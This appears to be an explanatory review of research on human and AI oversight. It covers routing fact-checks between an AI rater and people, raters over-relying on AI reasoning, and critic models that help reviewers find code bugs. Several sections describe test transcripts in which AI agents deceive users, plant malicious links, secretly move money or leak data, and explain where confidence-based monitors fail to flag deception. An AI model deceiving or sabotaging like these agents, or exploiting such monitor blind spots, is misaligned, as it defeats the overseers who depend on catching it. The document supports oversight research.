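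A likely reason is that the quotes save raters some searching but leave the judgement to them. A rater who reads that adults need 40 milligrams of vitamin C still has to work out whether that supports the sentence, and can notice if it doesn't. A rater given a finished argument and a verdict can more easily accept them without thinking further. On the uncertain sentences, the verdict is also the part of the AI rater's work most likely to be wrong, while a quote from a government website is as genuine as on any other sentence. Raters took much longer over each sentence with the quotes than with no help, which fits the idea that they were using the quotes to think. The extra time also makes each rating more expensive.

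The results don't give a precise ranking of displays. Over-reliance was significant when raters saw a verdict with reasoning, confidence, or both. It wasn't significant for a verdict alone or for reasoning without a verdict. But the largest of the nonsignificant drops was almost as big as the drop for a verdict with confidence, so the results don't show that a verdict alone is safe. The benefit of the quotes is also less certain than its p-value of 0.023 suggests, because the researchers compared nine displays with the unassisted group. If none of the displays had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be about a 19% chance of at least one p-value that low. The evidence for harm from reasoning with verdicts is much stronger, with p-values below 0.001.

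Raters over-relied on the AI rater even though both the instructions and the display warned them that it could be wrong. The researchers also offered some groups a bonus worth an extra hour's pay if at least 80% of their ratings were right. Among raters without assistance, those offered the bonus did better on the sentences the AI rater had got wrong (67.1% against 61.4%). But raters offered the bonus who saw the AI rater's reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them. The advantage of the quotes also shrank to 3.5 points in the bonus groups and was no longer significant.

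An independent experiment found a similar trade-off. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people hard factual questions with answers from a fictional AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. When Theta was wrong, people answered correctly 31.8% of the time with sources only, 21.8% with neither and 17.2% with an explanation only. When Theta was right, explanations helped more than sources did (78.2% against 73.4%).

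Participants always saw Theta's answer, so the experiment didn't test evidence without a verdict. The sources were real and mostly relevant, which isn't always true of an AI system's links. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source, which is a reason to put the quotes on the screen, as the Google DeepMind team did, instead of expecting raters to follow links.

### The best display depends on the routing

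Routing and assistance affect each other. Based on the rough figures in the table, the display with reasoning and verdicts would work better than the quotes if the AI rater were right on more than about 72% of the sentences that people see. Above about 78%, though, the AI rater alone would be more accurate than a person reading its report. The fuller display would therefore be the best choice only between about 72% and 78%, assuming that people react to it in the same way on easier sentences.

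Testing an assistant on a whole data set will make the most persuasive display look best, because the AI rater is usually right on such a set. The same display can do harm once the AI rater keeps the easy sentences and sends people only the uncertain ones.

Combining routing with the quotes gave the study's highest overall accuracy, 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for routing to unassisted people and 87.7% for the AI rater alone. For this result, the researchers ran the quotes display again and let everyone from the earlier rounds take part to get enough ratings.

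The two extra points probably didn't come from the quotes alone. If the AI rater kept the same 1,638 sentences, people must have rated about 238 of the remaining 280 correctly, or 85%. Individual raters with the same display got only 73.3% right in the second round. Many of the later raters had practised the task, and pooling several people's ratings may also have helped. The 91.3% result is good evidence that people and an AI rater together can beat the AI rater alone, but weak evidence of how much the quotes contributed.

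### What practice changed

A third round gave a fairer comparison because the researchers ran all the groups at the same time and opened them to the whole pool of raters. Many of these raters had done this task before, or similar ones for other teams. One group had no assistance, one saw the quotes, and two saw the full report, one with the confidence score and one without. The members of each group together rated all 1,918 sentences.

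Individual unassisted raters were now right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round, and on 74.1% of the 280 uncertain ones, up from 67.3% in the second round. Routing the uncertain sentences to them still worked, giving a combined accuracy of 90.3%. Showing raters the quotes no longer helped, as combined accuracy was almost the same, at 90.5%. Raters who saw the full report with a confidence score did worse than unassisted raters. They were right on only 70.0% of the uncertain sentences, and combined accuracy fell to 88.9%.

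Skilled raters benefit less from someone else's search results, and a persuasive mistake can overturn more of their correct judgements. So a display that helps new raters can be useless or harmful a few months later, when they are more skilled. Sending the sentences the AI rater was unsure about to human raters was more reliably useful than assisting those raters, because even the ones with the worst display were more accurate than the AI on these sentences. Changing the display according to the AI's confidence was no better than using a single display.

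Practice may not be the whole explanation. People who return to a task could be better at it from the start, and the researchers didn't follow a fixed group over time. The paper also gives two figures for the first-round majority vote, 80.6% in the main text and 84.7% in an appendix. The third-round figure is 85.8%, so the pooled verdicts improved by either about five points or about one. This discrepancy doesn't affect the first-round routing result, because that result depends only on the 280 uncertain sentences.

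### How far to trust the result

The gold labels came from people, so any misconception that the trained fact-checkers shared with the Prolific raters would have counted in the raters' favour. The researchers checked some of the labels and found them very accurate, but a gain of 31 sentences is small enough for label errors to matter. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) examined 1,749 items from 14 fact-checking data sets and found that 6.7% had the wrong label and another 9.1% were ambiguous. Fixing these problems moved one specialised fact-checking model from second place to fifth. At the same 6.7% error rate, about 129 of the Gemini sentences would have wrong labels, four times the gain from routing. Random label errors would mostly add noise to the comparison, but errors that people tend to share would favour the human raters, and these are probably concentrated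 in the uncertain sentences.

Better-qualified labellers don't necessarily remove the problem. In *DeepFact*, a study of AI-written research reports, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in their own fields, and hid claims with known answers among them. Working alone, the specialists labelled only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. The researchers then had AI checkers challenge the labels with evidence, and the specialists ruled on each dispute. After four rounds, accuracy on the hidden claims had risen to 90.9%. Those claims were much harder than a typical sentence from a chatbot, but the same procedure could test the gold labels in a study like Google DeepMind's. The procedure shows experts an AI system's verdict and the argument for it, which is what misled the Prolific raters, so the hidden claims are essential for checking that the experts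 aren't misled too.

Labels also depend on choices that a single accuracy figure does not show. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) built a Japanese data set in which every label has a reference date and a list of permitted sources. The answers to 46% of its questions can change over time, so a claim can be true when a chatbot makes it and false when a rater looks it up. The data set also marks whether each claim answers the user's question or adds a detail, and all six models they tested were less accurate on the direct answers. Jain and colleagues gave every sentence equal weight, so a wrong answer to the question counted the same as an error in an added detail.

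The researchers also chose the 0.62 cutoff using the same sentences they used to measure the result, which they call a key limitation. Trying many cutoffs and reporting one of the best makes the gain look slightly bigger than it would be on new sentences. The same cutoff worked with new human ratings in the third round, which is some reassurance, but the sentences and the AI rater's verdicts were the same as before.

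The claim that quotes do no harm has a different weakness. The researchers compared the final verdicts of separate groups and didn't ask raters for a verdict before showing them the quotes, so we can't tell which raters changed their minds. If the quotes misled some raters and corrected just as many others, the average would show no harm. The quotes also weren't a neutral selection, because they came from a displayed attempt that agreed with the AI rater's majority verdict. The AI rater was wrong on only 111 sentences, so the data rule out a large loss of accuracy but not a loss of a few points.

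Finally, fact-checking suits this kind of help unusually well. People can check a web page to settle whether phosphorus feeds algae, and a program can confirm that a quote from the page is genuine, but people can't look up whether an AI agent is hiding its intentions. Even in fact-checking, newer models can leave people very little to correct. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini answered 98.3% of one set of short factual questions correctly, compared with 81.7% for a majority vote of people.

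### What to measure before copying the method

A team that wants to copy the method should first find out whether its data has a group like those 280 sentences. It can run its AI rater on everything, then get gold labels for a few hundred low-confidence items and a random sample of the rest. Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 per claim to have three professionals check it from scratch. At that price, 280 labels would cost about $2,100, and a set as large as Google DeepMind's would cost about $14,400.

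The team should next measure how accurate people are on the low-confidence items without any help. It should test the people who will do the job, with the amount of practice they will have. If they are no more accurate than the AI rater on these items, the team needs a better way to pick items or better raters. If they are more accurate, the team should choose the cutoff on one part of the labelled data and test it on another, as Xu and colleagues and Shi and colleagues did in their later studies.

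Testing assistance is worthwhile only after that, and only on the items that people will really see. The team should record each rater's verdict before and after they see the assistance, and report accuracy separately for the items the AI rater got right and those it got wrong. It should repeat the test as raters gain experience and whenever it changes the AI rater. It should also keep sending people a small random sample of the high-confidence items. Otherwise, because items are routed by confidence, the team couldn't tell if the AI rater started making more mistakes with high confidence.

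## The same approach on reasoning, deception and safety tasks

Routing suited fact-checking well. In 2026 Rishub Jain, who was first author on the Google DeepMind study, led two larger projects that tried it on other kinds of judgement. Combining people with a model brought almost no gain in these projects, although always choosing the right judge for each case would still have beaten the better judge alone by about nine points in one project and nearly 13 in the other.

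Xu and colleagues gathered 1,886 items from nine sources. Most were questions with known answers, including logic puzzles, graduate-level science, web searches and questions about long stories. The other 306 were transcripts of an AI assistant at work, and raters had to say whether its behaviour was suspicious. In one transcript, a chatbot gives gardening lessons while trying to get its pupil to click a malicious link.

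GPT-5-mini answered every question 20 times. The researchers took its most common answer as its verdict and its average stated confidence in that answer as its confidence score. They also collected at least three answers per question from 420 people on Prolific. They left out one set of easy factual questions, used 40% of the rest to set the routing rules, and tested the rules on the remaining 952.

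GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% of those items, and the majority vote of people was right on 49.9%. The best routing rule reached 69.3%, with 660 right answers compared with GPT-5-mini's 656. Three of the four extra right answers came from the web-search questions, the task most like fact-checking. A study of this size had only about a 5% chance of detecting such a small effect, so the result is compatible with no gain.

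Shi and colleagues chose 3,957 items that were closer to the work of overseeing AI. Raters judged whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, whether a chatbot's last message was deceptive, or which of two replies a user had preferred. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people and compared the most common answer among three raters with the answers of two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. This time people were nearly as accurate as Sonnet. They were right on 62.5% of items, and Sonnet was right on 65.3%.

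Routing still did badly. The researchers tried 260 combinations of data set, confidence signal, rescaling method, and pairing of a model with assisted or unassisted people. Even with the best routing rule for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below the better single source. Picking the best rule after seeing the test results favors routing, but comparing it with the better source counts against it, because that source differed between data sets and a developer wouldn't always know which it was.

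The pooled results look slightly better. On the 3,163 items kept for testing, Sonnet alone scored 67.0%. Another method compared Sonnet's consistency across five attempts with the agreement among the three unassisted raters, and used the answer from the more consistent side. It scored 67.9%, a tiny gain of about 28 items. Choosing the correct side every time they differed would have scored 79.1%. The method again did well on web-search questions, raising accuracy from 81.2% to 85.8%.

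### Too few errors that people could correct

These are the four outcomes for unassisted people in both projects:

| | GPT-5-mini and people (952 items) | Sonnet and people (3,957 items) |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 41.0% | 49.8% |
| Only people right (opportunity) | 8.9% | 12.7% |
| Only the model right (risk) | 27.9% | 15.5% |
| Both wrong | 22.2% | 22.0% |
| Model alone | 68.9% | 65.3% |
| People alone | 49.9% | 62.5% |
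| Perfect chooser | 77.8% | 78.0% |

Low opportunity matters most in the GPT-5-mini column. People were right on 29% of the model's errors and 59% of its correct answers, so sending a batch of items to people improves accuracy only if the model is wrong on more than about 59% of the batch. In a batch of 100 items with 59 errors, people would get about 17 of the errors and 24 of the other items right, for a total of 41, the same as the model. GPT-5-mini was wrong on only 31% of all items, so the router needed to find a batch with almost twice that error rate.

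For Sonnet, the same calculation gives a break-even point of about 39%, a little above its overall error rate of 35%. If people did as well on the selected items as on similar ones elsewhere, a fairly weak signal should have been enough to reach it. So a shortage of correctable errors explains much of the first result but not the second.

Shi and colleagues also gave people more opportunity to correct the model than a developer should expect on a typical task, because they selected tasks on which a model scored below 70%. They rejected several promising tasks that left people almost nothing to correct. For example, a model already scored 95.8% at spotting hidden backdoors in programs and 96% on a data set about reward hacking.

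Detecting deception looked more promising. Deception transcripts made up 19% of Xu and colleagues' test items but a third of the items that only people got right. People tended to notice familiar kinds of manipulation, such as an assistant steering a conversation towards someone's email address. GPT-5-mini was better at noticing suspicious links and wrong amounts in routine transactions. On SHADE-Arena, a set of transcripts in which an AI agent may be secretly sabotaging an office task, a perfect chooser would have beaten the model by 21.9 points.

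Some of that 21.9 points may come from incorrect gold labels, though. Xu and colleagues labelled a SHADE-Arena transcript as deceptive only if the agent completed its secret task, so an agent that attempted sabotage and failed could count as innocent. Shi and colleagues, who also used SHADE-Arena, read one transcript and found that the agent had leaked the data, as the model said, although the model had seemed to have misled raters into a false accusation.

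The patterns in what people and models each caught didn't lead to a useful routing rule either. Shi and colleagues turned them into instructions for GPT-5.4-mini, which read each question and decided whether a person or a model should answer it. This scored 4.6 points higher than the model alone on a set of possibly deceptive messages, but 6.9 points lower on questions about cultural knowledge. Averaged across the eight data sets, it scored about a point lower than the model, a difference that could be chance. Many of the original patterns were based on only a few items, so it isn't surprising that they didn't carry over.

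### Confidence that doesn't mark the errors

A router also has to find the items that people get right and the model gets wrong. Xu and colleagues' router sent people only nine of the 85 such items. GPT-5-mini's average confidence on the other 76 was 0.70, not much lower than its 0.77 on items that it got right and people got wrong. Even the best cutoff, chosen using the test answers, would have raised accuracy only to 69.5%.

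Confidence was least useful for detecting deception. The researchers tried 39 ways of calculating it, and every one had an AUROC of about 0.5 on the deception transcripts, which is no better than chance.

Asking a model the same question several times reveals an error only if its answers vary. Shi and colleagues tested this with Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, which gave the same answer all five times on 62% of the SHADE-Arena items they tried. A model that misreads a transcript the same way every time is as consistent as one that understands it. On unsafe instructions to a household robot, the router failed to use 39 correct human answers because Sonnet's wrong answers were unanimous.

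Some of the rules were so conservative that they hardly combined people's answers with the model's. One rule for Gemini used people's answers on only 54 of the 3,163 test items. Another estimated each side's chance of being right from both confidence scores. It never used people's answers, so it corrected none of the 418 items that Gemini got wrong and people got right.

Some signals are better than a model's stated confidence. Shi and colleagues trained an add-on to Qwen that read the model's reasoning and answer and predicted whether the answer was right. On two sets of safety-related questions, it had an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.62 for agreement among five answers. But routing with the add-on still didn't consistently beat the better single source. One reason may be that people's accuracy is harder to predict. A similar add-on trained to predict it had an AUROC of only 0.61.

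### Showing people two candidate answers

Both projects also tried to improve the human judgements. Xu and colleagues did this on the 191 items where GPT-5-mini was least confident, and reported results for 122 of them. In *top-2 assistance*, raters saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, before giving their own.

Individual raters' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. But about two thirds of the improvement came from the 46 items that the model had answered correctly, where raters improved from 43.5% to 60.9%. On the 76 items the model had got wrong, raters went from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could easily be chance. Raters adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

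A router already has the model's correct answers, so teaching people to repeat them is of little use. Top-2 assistance added little to raters' accuracy. Their majority vote was right on 47 of the 122 items with it and 43 without it.

The suggestions worked best when they made an answer easier to check. For example, someone who had missed a detail in a long story could read a suggestion of what it might be, then go back and look for it. The suggestions did harm on tedious tasks, such as evaluating a deeply nested true-or-false expression, where a careful person could find the answer but could also avoid the work by accepting a suggestion.

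### Splitting the question into pieces

Xu and colleagues' other method, *subtask delegation*, tried to use people only for the parts of a question that were hard for the model. GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine subtasks, answered them and rated its confidence in each answer. A person had to answer any subtask on which its confidence was below 0.8, and the model then combined the results into a final answer.

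This makes sense for a question that chains several facts together, because a person can look up the one the model is missing. The results below compare the final answers with the majority vote of unassisted people. The samples are tiny, but some of the differences are large:

| Task | Unassisted people right | Right with subtask delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Web searches | 9 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Long stories | 6 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
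| Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions | 0 of 11 | 2 of 11 |
| Graduate-level science | 6 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Detecting deception | 9 of 17 | 0 of 17 |

People contributed almost nothing to the gain on stories, because the model was confident about nearly every subtask and answered it alone. In science, GPT-5-mini sometimes answered every subtask confidently but still reached the wrong conclusion, and the process had no way to catch the error.

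The approach failed on deception because GPT-5-mini split up the topic of the conversation instead of the question about it. It turned the gardening transcript into ten subtasks about weeds, groundcover plants, keeping cats away and the like, and none involved checking whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. In a case where an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, GPT-5-mini produced 14 subtasks about spreadsheet columns and payment checks. The model answered all 14 itself, so no person got a chance to notice the theft.

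A better prompt could probably fix this mistake. But the same kind of mistake could happen on any oversight task where the problem lies in the behaviour as a whole, because every small step can look fine.

### Assistance that makes people repeat the model's errors

Shi and colleagues changed both methods to address these problems. Sonnet now offered up to three candidate answers in random order, with its confidence hidden, so that raters wouldn't just pick the one it rated most likely. Gemini split questions into subtasks and had to explain why each one mattered to the original question. Raters could edit the answers Gemini filled in.

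Overall accuracy barely moved, but this hid two large changes in opposite directions. The "model right" figures below follow from the reported accuracies and differences:

| What raters saw | Model right | Model wrong | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, compared with Sonnet | 76% | 36.7% | 62.5% |
| Sonnet's candidate answers | 84% | 20.6% | 61.7% |
| Nothing, compared with Gemini | 78% | 36.2% | 62.5% |
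| Gemini's subtasks | 89% | 21.8% | 64.5% |

When people saw Sonnet's candidates, they corrected just over half as many of its errors as before. The opportunity fell from 12.7% to about 7.1%, which lowers the perfect chooser's accuracy from 78.0% to about 72.4%. Both the candidates and the subtasks removed much of people's ability to correct Sonnet's errors, but a team that looked only at the last column would conclude that the candidates were harmless and that the subtasks helped.

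One conversation shows how this can happen. A user asks a chatbot which statistic about eating disorders applies to them, and its answer assumes the user is male. When the user asks about this, the chatbot replies that it has no information about their gender. The gold label for this reply is "deceptive", and all three unassisted raters agreed. Sonnet favoured a candidate that described the reply as truthful, and two of the three raters who saw the candidates accepted it, although another candidate on the screen gave the correct reading.

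Offering alternatives did little to prevent this. On the set of possibly deceptive messages, when Sonnet's favoured candidate was wrong but another was right, raters who picked a candidate chose the right one only 11% of the time. Delegation also left people little to do. On the cultural knowledge questions, Gemini had filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people mostly reviewed its work.

Subtasks could also mislead people when the model's own answer was correct. For one question, three raters had to name a Danish film director born a certain number of years after two other people. Gemini's final answer was right, but the raters saw only its subtasks. Each rater started from a different fact that Gemini had filled in, and each reached a different wrong director.

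The effects varied greatly between tasks. Both methods raised accuracy by over 30 points on a small set of questions about when to treat groups of people differently. On web searches, Sonnet's candidates lowered accuracy by 26 points, probably because Sonnet had no search tool when it wrote them. On detailed instructions that a household robot should have refused, people's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with candidates and 84.9% with subtasks. Accuracy on safe instructions rose, but in a safety check that may not make up for missing more unsafe ones.

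Routing didn't make up for the harm from Gemini's subtasks. Raters who worked with the subtasks reported more confidence, so the router used their answers more often, but the overall result was 0.5 points less accurate than when it routed to unassisted people. That difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign of a benefit.

In Xu and colleagues' study, by contrast, candidate answers didn't reduce accuracy on the model's errors. That study used only low-confidence items, and unassisted raters were right on only 19% of the errors, so there were few correct judgements for the candidate answers to overturn. Neither project tried showing raters evidence without a verdict, as the fact-checking study did.

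### How firm these results are

The comparison of assistance methods wasn't a randomised experiment. Shi and colleagues ran each condition as a separate study on Prolific, and their records don't show that they assigned people at random. Some groups were also very small. Only 11 people judged the household robot tasks unassisted, compared with 21 who saw candidates and 43 who saw subtasks, so a few unusually careful raters could explain much of that difference. The overall drop on the model's errors is harder to dismiss, because it appeared with both methods and resembles the over-reliance in the fact-checking study.

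Each assistance method also used a different model, so we can't tell from the results whether candidates or subtasks work better. Subtasks might have done worse with Sonnet, or candidates might have done better with Gemini.

The raters weren't specialists. Doctors or security engineers might correct errors that the people on Prolific missed, especially on technical questions. The unassisted raters may have used AI too, because Xu and colleagues let them use other AI tools as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively. Xu and colleagues also accidentally listed the correct answer first on every graduate-level science question. People picked the first option 38% of the time on those questions, compared with 21% on other multiple-choice questions, so their science scores are probably too high.

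Newer models have since replaced all three main models. Better models could make different kinds of errors, and a more capable assistant could also be more persuasive when it is wrong.

Shi and colleagues also describe two mistakes that nearly reversed their conclusions about assistance. Some of their unassisted answers came from an earlier round of data collection, so one data set had about seven votes per question without assistance and three with it. Because larger groups vote more accurately, assistance looked worse than it was. On another data set, their software threw out 26% of the unassisted answers because of formatting but almost none of the answers given with subtasks, which made subtasks look better than they were. They fixed both problems, but anyone comparing groups of raters could easily make the same mistakes.

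### What earlier experiments found

The disappointing results fit a broader pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, using standard deviations to compare studies with different scales. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

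The combination beat both people and the AI by 0.46 when people were better at the task, but did worse than the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. In one experiment, people were right on 81% of bird photographs and the AI on 73%, and together they reached 90%. When the same experiment tested them on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached only 69%.

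Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that this split comes from who does the choosing. The arithmetic of the perfect chooser doesn't explain the split, because it applies equally to people and the AI. But in more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. People who are good at a task are probably good at telling when the AI is wrong, while people who are bad at it have little basis for overruling the AI.

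This is a problem for oversight by raters who are less accurate than the model. Routing avoids part of it because software chooses the answer and can keep the model's by default. That may be why both 2026 projects ended up close to the model's accuracy instead of well below it.

The type of task mattered too. Combinations lost 0.27 on tasks with a fixed set of options, which include most rating work. They gained 0.19 on tasks such as writing or making images, but that gain is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

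The average may not hold in every case. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on scalable oversight, points out that the loss wasn't significant when only the studies from 2022 and 2023 were counted. The experiments also mostly tested people reacting to an AI's output. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reports that combining judgements that people and AI make separately has worked much better. For example, the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of medical professionals and AI models outperformed groups made up of only one or the other.

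A later version of the 2025 paper, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed all 74 papers behind the 2024 average. Most of the experiments never told people whether their decisions had been right, so people had no good way to learn when to trust the AI. Explanations were associated with better results when people also got this feedback and worse results when they didn't. The evidence is tentative because the studies differed in many other ways. The obvious way to test this with raters is to mix in items with known answers and tell them after each one whether they were right. That would be hard for deception, where reliable answers are scarce.

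Generative AI doesn't seem to have changed the average much. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis with 420 mostly newer papers, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. Leaving out the most unusual experiments reduced the shortfall to 0.20. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI working alone, so most of this research can't show whether people improved on the AI alone.

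The agents' work was only lightly checked. The researchers reviewed 30 papers at each stage, and a model from another company checked random samples of 30. That model found no wrong numbers in its 30 papers, but a sample this small could miss an error that affects up to about one paper in ten.

Combinations of people and AI in *AutoAnalysis* did better when each handled different parts of a task. The 2024 analysis had little evidence on this because only three of its 106 experiments had divided the work in advance. The new result is only a correlation, and one of many that the researchers tested. The gardening transcript shows that dividing the work can also leave the original question unanswered, so a team that tries it should first check that a person or model is still responsible for answering that question.

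## AI critics that help people find bugs

In the fact-checking and safety studies, raters often accepted a model's verdict or candidate answer when it was wrong. A critic is a model with a narrower task: it points to a particular fault in another model's work, and a person then evaluates the criticism. Code suits this approach because a reviewer can often check an alleged bug by reading a few lines or running the program.

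OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports that people found flaws in summaries much more often when they saw a model's critiques. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) introduces CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reviews short pieces of code from ChatGPT. In one example, ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called "/safedir". Its code checked whether the file's location began with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that a folder with a similar name, such as "/safedir2", would also pass, but it exaggerated several smaller issues in the same critique.

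### Planting bugs to train the critic

To train a critic, raters have to say which critiques are good, but raters miss bugs too, which is the problem the critic is supposed to solve. A rater who can't find a bug can't tell that a critique missed it. McAleese and colleagues addressed this by paying contractors to insert bugs, so that each rater knew about at least one real bug.

A contractor took some of ChatGPT's code, added a subtle bug, and explained the bug as if they had found it in a review. McAleese and colleagues give the example of a function that makes a list of empty lists. The contractor changes it so that every entry is the same empty list, which means that adding something to one entry adds it to all of them. Contractors also tried an existing critic on each bug and were supposed to make sure it missed the bug at least once in three attempts.

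The same contractor then ranked three model-written critiques along with their own explanation of the bug. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model and the critic with RLHF. Raters agreed more about whether a critique mentioned a known bug than about its other qualities. Critics trained without planted bugs did far worse, although GPT-4 rather than people graded that comparison.

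The drawback is that the bugs people plant differ from the ones models make by accident. The trained critic tended to miss the kinds of error that contractors rarely planted.

### Missed bugs against invented bugs

A critique with more comments is more likely to mention the real bug, but also more likely to include a trivial complaint or a bug that doesn't exist. With training alone, CriticGPT raised fewer false alarms than ordinary ChatGPT but could miss more bugs. The researchers therefore added a search that produces longer critiques.

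The search makes the critic start by quoting a piece of the code, which forces it to comment on something. The critic writes four versions, and the search keeps the two that the reward model scores highest and makes the critic extend them with another comment. After four rounds there are 28 critiques to choose from, and the search picks the one with the highest total:

total = reward model's score + bonus × number of comments

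Suppose a critique with two comments scores 1.0 and one with five comments scores 0.4. With a bonus of 0.1 per comment, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the short critique wins. With a bonus of 0.3, they are 1.6 and 1.9, so the long one wins. By changing the bonus, a developer can choose whether the critic misses more bugs or invents more, without retraining it. The researchers didn't know which setting would give the best training data for ChatGPT, because finding out would have taken a separate round of data collection and training for each setting.

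### In what sense the team won

The human reviewers came from the pool of contractors who helped train ChatGPT. They had a median of five years' experience with the programming language Python, could run the code, and took a median of about 50 minutes per critique. Some worked alone, while others started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. Other contractors then compared the critiques without knowing who or what had written them. These are the results for bugs that ChatGPT had made by accident and an earlier rater had caught:

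| | People alone | CriticGPT alone | People with CriticGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred to a critique by people alone | – | 62.8% of the time | 60.4% of the time |
| Real problems covered | Fewest | About as many as the team | About as many as CriticGPT |
| Invented bugs and trivial complaints | Fewest | Most | In between |

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that people with CriticGPT's help outperformed people without it 60% of the time. This figure is how often raters preferred the critiques written with CriticGPT's help, not the share of bugs they found, and 50% would mean no difference. CriticGPT's own critiques did at least as well on this measure, since the gap of 2.4 points is within the margin of error. So there is no sign that adding a person made raters like the critiques more.

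Contractors working with CriticGPT covered more real problems than people alone and invented fewer than CriticGPT alone. A smaller bonus in the search would have made CriticGPT invent fewer problems but also cover fewer real ones, and no setting of the search matched the team on both counts. Contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments but less often added their own, so they mostly corrected its false alarms, not its omissions. Whether this is worth a reviewer's time depends on how much damage a false alarm does.

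On planted bugs, CriticGPT caught many more than people did, and raters preferred its critiques more than 80% of the time. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to people writing shorter reviews, and secondarily to gaps in people's knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs. Neither set of bugs gives a neutral comparison, because a person had already caught every accidental bug, which favours people, and the planted bugs resembled CriticGPT's training data, which favours CriticGPT.

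The critic also found problems in ChatGPT's real training data. The researchers ran it on answers that one rater had called "flawless", most of which weren't code. When it reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, and 24% of the time they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters marked "flawless" answers down this far only 6% of the time. But the two groups weren't alike, because the critic had picked out suspicious answers for the first. Some reviewers may also have believed in problems that didn't exist, as OpenAI acknowledges trainers sometimes do.

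Finding more problems doesn't necessarily help people reach the right verdict. McAleese and colleagues tested this by giving contractors two solutions to a hard programming problem and 20 minutes to decide which one worked, without running the code. Software tests determined which solution was correct. Critiques from an early version of the critic, without the search, made no significant difference to the contractors' accuracy. The researchers suspect the critic was at a disadvantage because they had used a lot of computing to find solutions to such hard problems and very little to criticise them. They did not test whether ChatGPT would write better code after training on ratings from people with a critic.

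### Code review inside AI laboratories

CriticGPT saw one short piece of code at a time. Newer reviewers work on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code, and they can read the surrounding code and run it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe one that checks every pull request at OpenAI. Maja Trębacz had also designed CriticGPT's search, but the new team deliberately let its reviewer miss some bugs to avoid false alarms, because engineers stop using a tool that wastes their time. The team wanted comments with a high expected value:

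value = P(right) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(wrong) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a comment has a 50% chance of being right, takes five minutes to check, and wastes another ten minutes if it is wrong. If catching the bug would save an hour, the comment saves an average of 30 − 5 − 5 = 20 minutes. If catching the bug would save only five minutes, the comment wastes an average of 7.5 minutes, and even a comment that was certain to be right would save no time overall.

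Engineers at OpenAI change their code after 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments. The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding model. Of those comments, 46% lead to a change, compared with 53% of comments on code written by people. These figures don't show exactly how many comments are right, because an engineer may ignore a correct comment about something minor or accept a wrong one to get the code merged.

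Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a reviewer in which several AI agents look for bugs in parallel and then try to rule out false alarms. A review takes about 20 minutes and typically costs $15 to $25. Anthropic reports that engineers mark less than 1% of the reviewer's findings as incorrect. After the company introduced it, the share of pull requests with substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. The reviewer finds something in 84% of changes longer than 1,000 lines and 31% of those under 50 lines. It once flagged a one-line change that would have stopped people from logging in to a service, and the engineer said they would have missed it.

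The 1% probably understates the error rate, because an engineer who doubts a finding may move on without marking it. Anthropic was also announcing a product it sells. Still, both companies' figures suggest that the comments are useful often enough for engineers to keep reading them, which is a more practical test than CriticGPT's preference ratings.

Neither company reports what share of bugs its reviewer misses in everyday use. OpenAI's closest test used problems that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed. The newer reviewer found a consistently smaller share of these in Codex's code than in people's code, and the amount of computing it used made more of a difference on Codex's code. The test couldn't include bugs that both the earlier reviewer and the engineers had overlooked. CriticGPT's contractors planted bugs in code, and doing the same in real pull requests would give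 a rough estimate of how many bugs the reviewers miss.

Trębacz (2025), in a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explained that results on Codex's code may be weaker because the same model writes and reviews it. When reviewing, the model could miss the same errors it missed when writing. But a closely related model can still expose errors when it is given a different task. McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to predict only whether someone had planted a bug. On the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time.

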